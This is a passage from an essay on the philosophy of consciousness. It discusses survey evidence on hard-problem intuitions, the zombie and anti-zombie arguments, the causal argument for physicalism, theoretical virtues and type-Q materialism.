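| 60 | Findings, with a warning that the relation is controversial | 47% | 57% |

Participants in the first two surveys also rated matching statements about water and H2O. In the first, they were about as willing to say that pain is brain activity as that water is H2O. In the second, they agreed somewhat more about water. Neither Levine nor Kripke would have led us to expect this, since both thought the two cases are obviously different.

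In the third survey, Díaz looked at the reasons people gave for denying that pain is just brain activity. Fifteen wrote something like "pain is more than just neural activity", and fifteen complained that brain science is not yet good enough, with four people in both groups. The people who sorted the answers often disagreed, so these numbers are rough.

The fourth survey had 119 participants and added two opposing statements, including one that brain activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. On a combined score, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a problem, 48 per cent leaned away, and the rest were exactly in the middle. People who thought the science was good and fairly complete were less likely to see a problem. A reflective or inward-looking style of thinking made no clear difference. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, that they come from doubts about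 the science when they occur, and that there is probably no hard problem.

The first conclusion has some support, but the other two go too far. People who are sure that pain is more than brain activity may rate the science badly because of that belief. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether introspective people accounted for the link. However, the questionnaire measured introspection with statements such as that examining one's feelings helps to solve personal problems, and someone can be very aware of a toothache without believing that.

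The averages in the fourth survey also suggest that the wording matters a great deal. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants on average leaned slightly towards both the statement that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24) and the statement that it cannot explain what pain is like (4.33). Perhaps many of them took "the properties of pain" to mean things like where it is and how long it lasts.

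Other studies are just as hard to interpret. In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that the more people connected a phenomenon with subjective experience, the less they expected science to explain it fully. But as Díaz reports, critics pointed out that on average people still expected science to explain most of the phenomena. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither, while the others tended to say it could see red but not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single concept that covers both experiences. Chalmers replies that "see" often means just detecting something, which a robot can do.

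### What philosophers say

The PhilPapers survey of 2009 asked professional philosophers about zombies. Chalmers, who ran it with David Bourget, gives the results:

| View of zombies | Share |
|---|---|
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23% |
| Inconceivable | 16% |
| Undecided or another answer | 25% |

In the same survey, 56 per cent accepted physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, they also asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness. About 62 per cent said yes and about 30 per cent said no.

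More philosophers gave the type-B physicalist's answer about zombies than any other, and only about one in six gave the type-A answer. Many more accepted Chalmers' premise that zombies are conceivable than his conclusion that they are possible. These are the considered opinions of people who know the arguments, so they do not show what anyone would think without training in philosophy.

### If the intuitions are rare, learned or local

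A puzzle can be real even if few people feel it. Hardly anyone wonders why the sky is dark at night, but astronomers had good reason to, because an endless, unchanging universe full of stars would have a bright sky. They could derive their puzzle from premises that other people accepted, whereas Chalmers starts from the claim that there is more to experience than functions. He has cited how many people agree with that claim as a reason Dennett has more to prove, and he would lose that reason if the intuition turned out to be rare.

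Illusionists would also have a problem, because they expect nearly everyone to have the illusion. If most people with normal brains don't have it, illusionists will have to attribute it to training in philosophy instead. Chalmers says that a good solution to the meta-problem should explain why some people have the intuitions and others lack them.

People may instead learn the intuitions, or have them only in some cultures. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that an English-speaking background distorts how philosophers discuss experience. If her argument also holds for the hard problem, a historian could explain the intuitions without mentioning consciousness, and the debunking argument would be easier to defend. A realist could answer that people also have to learn to notice the blind spot in each eye, which exists whether or not they notice it. But anatomists can confirm the blind spot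 by examining the eye, and nobody has a similar check on the intuition that pain is more than brain activity.

Irvine, one of the commentators on the 2018 paper, adds that people may differ in how much weight they give to an intuition. Someone might agree that it is odd for a brain to feel anything, and then think no more about it. A survey that records only agreement would put that person in the same group as Chalmers.

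The best evidence against a purely cultural origin comes from Maciej Chudek and colleagues, who in 2013 found signs in more than one culture that people naturally think of the self as something that could move from one body to another. Chalmers cites this as evidence for a more universal dualism, but points out that it is about selves. That is a different question, because someone who thinks a self could change bodies might still accept that a complete account of the brain would explain why a burn hurts.

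## Which kinds of argument can bear on the hard problem

Surveys can show how many people think that pain is more than brain activity, but not whether they are right. Brain scans cannot show this either, because a type-B physicalist, an epiphenomenalist and a Russellian monist all expect the same scans. Some interactionists predict that physicists will find an effect of experience on matter, but nobody has found one.

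People can still have good reasons to change their minds. Suppose a woman believes that pain makes her pull her hand off a hot stove, that physical causes fully explain the movement, and that pain is not physical. If someone points out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, she has a reason to give up one of them, even though she has learned nothing new about her brain. Which one she should give up depends on her grounds for each, which can include scientific evidence.

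### The anti-zombie argument

One way to challenge an argument is to show that the same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion. In *The anti-zombie argument*, Frankish (2007) tries to do this to the zombie argument by using anti-zombies, which are physical duplicates of us that are conscious because of the physical facts alone. If physicalists are right, we are anti-zombies.

| Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
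|---|---|
| Zombies are conceivable. | Anti-zombies are conceivable. |
| If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible. | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible. |
| If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical. |
| Therefore, consciousness is not physical. | Therefore, consciousness is physical. |

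The mere possibility of anti-zombies would show that the physical facts of our world guarantee that we are conscious. A world of anti-zombies has the same physical facts as ours, and there they guarantee that people are conscious, so no possible world has those facts without consciousness.

The zombie and anti-zombie arguments cannot both be sound. If God copied everything physical in our universe and added nothing else, the people in the copy would be either anti-zombies, who are conscious, or zombies, who are not. Zombies are impossible in the first case, and anti-zombies in the second. So anyone who finds both conceivable has to accept that some conceivable things are impossible.

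Stephen Yablo had made a similar point about a god that exists in every possible world if it exists in any. It seems conceivable that such a god exists, and also conceivable that no such god exists. But these cannot both be possible, because if the god exists in one possible world, there is no possible world without it.

Chalmers answers that neither the necessary god nor the truth of physicalism is ideally conceivable, though he grants that we may be unable to rule them out at first glance. He thinks reasoning alone can establish the link between conceivability and possibility. If zombies are ideally conceivable, it then follows a priori that they are possible and physicalism is false. He adds that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He does not think this is obvious enough to use as a premise against physicalism, but he says physicalists cannot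 use the opposite claim as a premise either.

Frankish replies that defenders of anti-zombies can argue in the same way, from the conceivability of anti-zombies to the conclusion that zombies are not ideally conceivable. It also does not matter whether zombies or anti-zombies are harder to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone cannot rule out either possibility.

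Chalmers was answering a version of the argument that asks us to conceive directly that the physical facts *necessarily* bring experience with them. He objects that we would then be conceiving of a fact about all possible worlds, and so conceiving that his own principle is false. Frankish's version avoids the objection because it only requires us to imagine a person whose experiences are brain states.

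Frankish concludes that defenders of zombies must find something wrong with anti-zombies without relying on the conceivability of zombies. If they do so with a separate argument against physicalism, they no longer need the zombie argument. His demand is fair for someone who simply finds zombies easy to imagine. It seems too strong for Chalmers, who also has his argument from structure and dynamics, though that argument won't persuade readers who doubt it.

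Type-B physicalists can use the stand-off as a reason to reject the link between conceivability and possibility. Type-A physicalists can keep the link, deny that zombies are conceivable and accept the anti-zombie argument. They would then also have to reject Russellian monism, because the argument implies that physical structure is enough for consciousness, whatever the hidden nature of matter.

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll gives a similar argument but doubts that either version will persuade people who are satisfied with the opposing view. He puts more weight on what physicists know about matter.

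### The causal argument for physicalism

Papineau's argument from the effects of pain does not depend on what anyone can conceive. In its general form, it runs as follows:

1. Experiences have physical effects. For example, pain makes a cook pull her hand off a stove.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.
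4. Therefore, experiences are physical.

The third line rules out a coincidence. Two gunmen may happen to shoot a man at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him on its own. If pain were a separate, sufficient cause alongside the brain process, something like this would happen every time anyone flinched. A dualist could reply that this is no coincidence, because a psychophysical law ties the pain to the brain process. But the person would then have flinched even without the pain, so it is hard to see what the pain contributes.

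Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, reports that a growing number of philosophers consider this the best argument for physicalism, if not the only one. Evidence from physics bears on its second premise, causal closure. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* points out that if closure is true, we know it from science and not a priori. According to a blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, Papineau thinks the evidence accumulated over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century, when physicalism also became a leading view. If he is right, observations have already changed philosophers' minds about consciousness, although no observation could distinguish a person from a zombie.

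Quantum physics complicates the wording of closure, because a radioactive atom may have no sufficient cause to decay at one moment rather than another. According to *causal closure principles and emergentism*, Papineau has therefore also stated closure as the claim that physical causes fix the chances of physical effects. Under this version, an experience that changed the chance of a decay would violate closure, even though the decay was never certain.

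Some philosophers try to derive causal closure from the conservation of energy and momentum, since a non-physical mind that pushed on neurons would seem to add energy to the brain. Gibb, in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, argues that conservation alone does not establish closure, even if no non-physical energy exists. The derivation needs at least two further claims about causation, one of which is that something non-physical could affect a physical system only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum. An interactionist can question that claim without rejecting any conservation law.

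Carroll offers more direct evidence. People consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. Physicists describe these particles and forces with a theory called the Core Theory. It leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but Carroll argues that it covers everything in a human body. Experiments have confirmed it for collisions in which particles exchange up to a hundred billion electronvolts of energy, whereas the chemical reactions in a body involve less than a hundred electronvolts. Any unknown force strong enough to affect neurons should already have shown up in experiments.

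He gives the example of electrons that could be either "happy" or "sad" as well as having the properties physicists know about. The way particles scatter off one another depends on how many different states they can be in, so these electrons would scatter differently from the ones physicists observe. If every electron were permanently happy, the results would not change, but the happiness would also make no difference to what electrons do.

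This is strong evidence for closure, but it comes from experiments that usually collide only a few particles at a time, whereas a brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll admits that existing data do not strictly rule out laws that take effect only in complex systems. He considers such laws very unlikely because, in the Core Theory, what happens at each point depends only on the fields at that point, so an electron should behave the same way in a brain as in a rock. He adds that a brain is practically empty space by the standards of particle physics, so the number of particles in it gives no reason to expect new laws there.

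### How opponents of physicalism can reply

Interactionists can reject closure, but Carroll asks them to write down how they would change the equations and what would happen to conservation of energy. Chalmers and McQueen's work on collapse is one attempt to be this specific. Epiphenomenalists can accept all of Carroll's physics and reject the argument's first premise instead.

Russellian monists can accept that experiences have physical effects without adding a second cause, because they take experience to be the hidden nature of the physical cause. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) defends a different view, that the universe as a whole has mental properties that explain why it is orderly. He argues against Carroll that this view need not change the known laws of physics or violate causal closure.

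In a blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll answers the panpsychist Philip Goff with an analogy that would also apply to these views. One coffee cup rests on an iron table, and an identical cup on a wooden table of the same shape. The iron helps hold up the first cup, but the difference between iron and wood doesn't help explain why cups don't fall. Similarly, he argues, if matter would behave the same way whether or not it had a mental nature, we learn nothing about human behaviour by supposing that it has one.

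Carroll seems right about behaviour. But Goff wants to explain why anyone has experiences, and someone who asks what the table is made of does need to know whether it is iron. Carroll also argues that a zombie would make the same claims about its inner life, so our own claims are no evidence for a mental nature. This is a form of the debunking argument, so Chalmers' replies to that argument apply here too.

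The causal argument can therefore give someone a good reason to accept physicalism if she is more confident that pain moves her hand and that physics is closed than that everything ideally conceivable is possible. If its premises are true, the argument excludes epiphenomenalism and interactionism, but not Russellian monism, unless "physical" means only what physics describes. It also does not explain why the firing of C-fibres should hurt.

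### Simplicity and other virtues

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. In 1995 Chalmers proposed judging theories of consciousness partly in this way. He listed five criteria for comparing psychophysical laws, but we can also use them to compare a law with an identity.

If neuroscientists establish that pain always accompanies the firing of C-fibres, a type-B physicalist will call the link an identity, and a dualist will call it a basic law.

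| Criterion | Pain is C-fibre firing | A basic law links C-fibre firing to pain |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | It needs no basic properties beyond those in physics, but it needs an unusual kind of identity. | It needs an extra basic property, but a familiar kind of principle. |
| Internal coherence | It is coherent if some ideally conceivable things are impossible. | It is coherent if people can know about experiences that may have no effect on what they say. |
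| Fit with other theories | It fits causal closure, but other sciences seem to have no identities of this kind. | It fits causal closure if pain has no separate physical effects. |
| Fit with our own experience | People feel pain when their C-fibres fire. | People feel pain when their C-fibres fire. |
| Fit with common sense | Pain moves hands, but many people think it is more than nerve activity. | Pain is more than nerve activity, but it may not move hands. |

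Identifying experiences with physical states does not reduce the number of principles a physicalist needs. If a dualist discovered one elegant law covering every experience, a physicalist could adopt it by replacing "produces" with "is". The physicalist's theory is simpler only because it has fewer kinds of basic property.

Physicalism has the advantage of needing one fewer basic property, but scientists sometimes accept a new basic property when they need one, as Maxwell did with charge. Chalmers also thinks that physicalists must accept a strong necessity in its place, one that makes a coherently described situation impossible for no further reason. Nobody knows how to weigh an extra property against an extra kind of necessity, so two careful people could apply the same criteria and disagree.

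The identity claim is more plausible to anyone who is confident that pain causes hand movements. But the claim that pain causes them is already a premise of the causal argument, so counting it again as separate support would be a mistake.

We also cannot use simplicity to decide what a theory has to explain. Illusionism needs neither a basic law nor an unusual identity, so it is simpler than theories that need one or the other. Chalmers would reply that illusionism is simple because it leaves out experience. He also expected that several theories might pass all five tests.

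### Physicalism without a priori arguments

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that evidence could lead us to revise any of our beliefs, including those that seem true by definition. If he was right, nobody can draw a sharp line between what reasoning alone establishes and what we learn from observation. The zombie argument depends on that line, because "conceivable" means "not ruled out by reasoning alone." Chalmers calls physicalists who reject the line "type-Q," and Patricia Churchland may be one of them.

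Mandik and Weisberg defend the view in *Type-Q Materialism*. For the sake of argument, they accept Chalmers' demand that physicalists be able to deduce every fact from the physical facts. But a particle-by-particle description of a brain would be far too long for anyone to understand. We would need a theory to pick out what matters in it, which neuroscientists do not yet have. They might change the concept of experience while developing that theory, and the deduction could then be easy.

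Concepts have changed before. People once thought that solid objects had no gaps in them. When physicists discovered that tables are mostly empty space, they revised the idea of solidity instead of concluding that nothing is solid. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots from Mars. We might then conclude that cats are not animals, although "cats are animals" had seemed true by definition.

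Chalmers and Jackson reply to such cases by putting everything we could discover into the description and asking what a perfect reasoner would conclude from it. If cats are robots, the description includes that fact, and the reasoner can work out what to call them. Mandik and Weisberg answer that we are not perfect reasoners, and that we cannot predict what our concepts will be like once we have the theory.

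In support, they cite Broad, who wrote that if chemistry is emergent, even his archangel could not predict how silver behaves without having observed it. Scientists now understand how the right physical conditions produce silver, and Mandik and Weisberg suggest that our intuitions about experience may be as unreliable as Broad's about silver. The example is weaker than it looks because Broad left it undecided whether chemistry was emergent, and his argument about the smell of ammonia did not depend on the answer.

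Mandik and Weisberg also question whether experience alone can justify the belief that we have it. They borrow a story from Michael Lynch about a demon who steals experiences. While an argument distracts you, the demon removes the taste of your wine but leaves your belief that you are tasting it. If he could do this to one experience, he could do it to all of them in turn. So they argue that to know you are conscious, you need other beliefs that rule out the demon.

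The story shows that an inattentive person could be wrong about one experience. It is less effective against Chalmers, who thinks a taste can be part of your belief when you attend to it. If so, the demon could not remove the taste without changing the belief. Mandik and Weisberg would have to show that this account of belief is mistaken, as illusionists also try to do.

They answer the zombie argument by saying, "We accept that zombies are conceivable. We just don't care." They think nothing can be ruled out by reasoning alone, so they aren't surprised that zombies can't be. They expect scientists to settle on a theory that explains experience in terms of what the brain does, because such a theory will be simpler and predict more.

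Chalmers replies that type-Q physicalists only postpone the choice between the other kinds of physicalism. They can say that explaining the functions explains everything, as Dennett does. They can identify experiences with brain states because the two are so closely correlated, or they can wait for a new kind of explanation. In each case, he says, they face the same objections as other physicalists who take that position.

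This reply is right about what type-Q physicalists still have to explain, but it does not save the zombie argument. If Quine was right, Chalmers cannot infer what is possible from our present concepts. But then type-Q physicalists cannot use a priori arguments either. They have to leave the matter to science and, where rival theories predict the same observations, rely on simplicity and other theoretical virtues.

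### What each side would have to produce

A functional analysis of experience could establish type-A physicalism. It would have to be like the analysis of "gene" as "whatever stores hereditary traits and passes them on". People who understood the word "experience" would have to agree, on reflection, that anything performing the specified function has experiences. Saying that a zombie has none would then be a contradiction.

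Mandik and Weisberg mention one candidate, from the philosopher David Rosenthal. A man storms around his house snarling that he isn't angry, and later realises that he was. They suggest that his anger became conscious when he became conscious of it, and that there was then something it was like for him to be angry. If being conscious of a state is a function, such as keeping track of it in the right way, then experience is a function too. Chalmers could object that "conscious of" is ambiguous in the same way "represent" is, since a zombie can keep track of its states without experiencing them.

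A successful functional analysis of consciousness would not quite prove physicalism, because something non-physical might perform the function. But as Frankish points out, every other function we know of seems to have a physical mechanism, so it would be reasonable to expect one here too.

A proof that zombies are contradictory would also be enough, even if the contradiction isn't obvious. The phrase "a fraction whose square is 2" looks fine, but a few lines of algebra show that no such fraction exists. Kirk's attempt at a comparable proof about zombies leaves out a step. A better proof would start from premises about experience that Chalmers accepts.

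Type-B physicalists do not have to show that zombies are contradictory. Chalmers thinks that ideal conceivability guarantees a certain kind of possibility, and they could strengthen their case with a clear example, unrelated to consciousness, of something ideally conceivable that is not possible in that sense. The identity of water with H2O does not provide one, because a world with XYZ in place of H2O is possible. Alternatively, they could explain why such impossibilities would arise only when we think about experience.

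Chalmers needs an argument for the link between conceivability and possibility that a physicalist could accept without already rejecting physicalism, and he has sketched one. He says that we talk about possible worlds largely to make sense of what people think, what their words mean and what follows from what. A notion of possibility suited to this purpose has to depend on what is coherent, so he sees no place for worlds that are coherent but impossible. A physicalist can reply that this may be the right notion for studying thought but the wrong one for finding out what experience is. Chalmers would then have to show that we have no good use for a second notion of possibility.

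Opponents of physicalism could also try to strengthen their own theories. Interactionists could predict a departure from the Core Theory precisely enough for physicists to look for it. Russellian monists could solve the combination problem. Neither result would prove that zombies are possible, but each would remove one of the main reasons for preferring physicalism.
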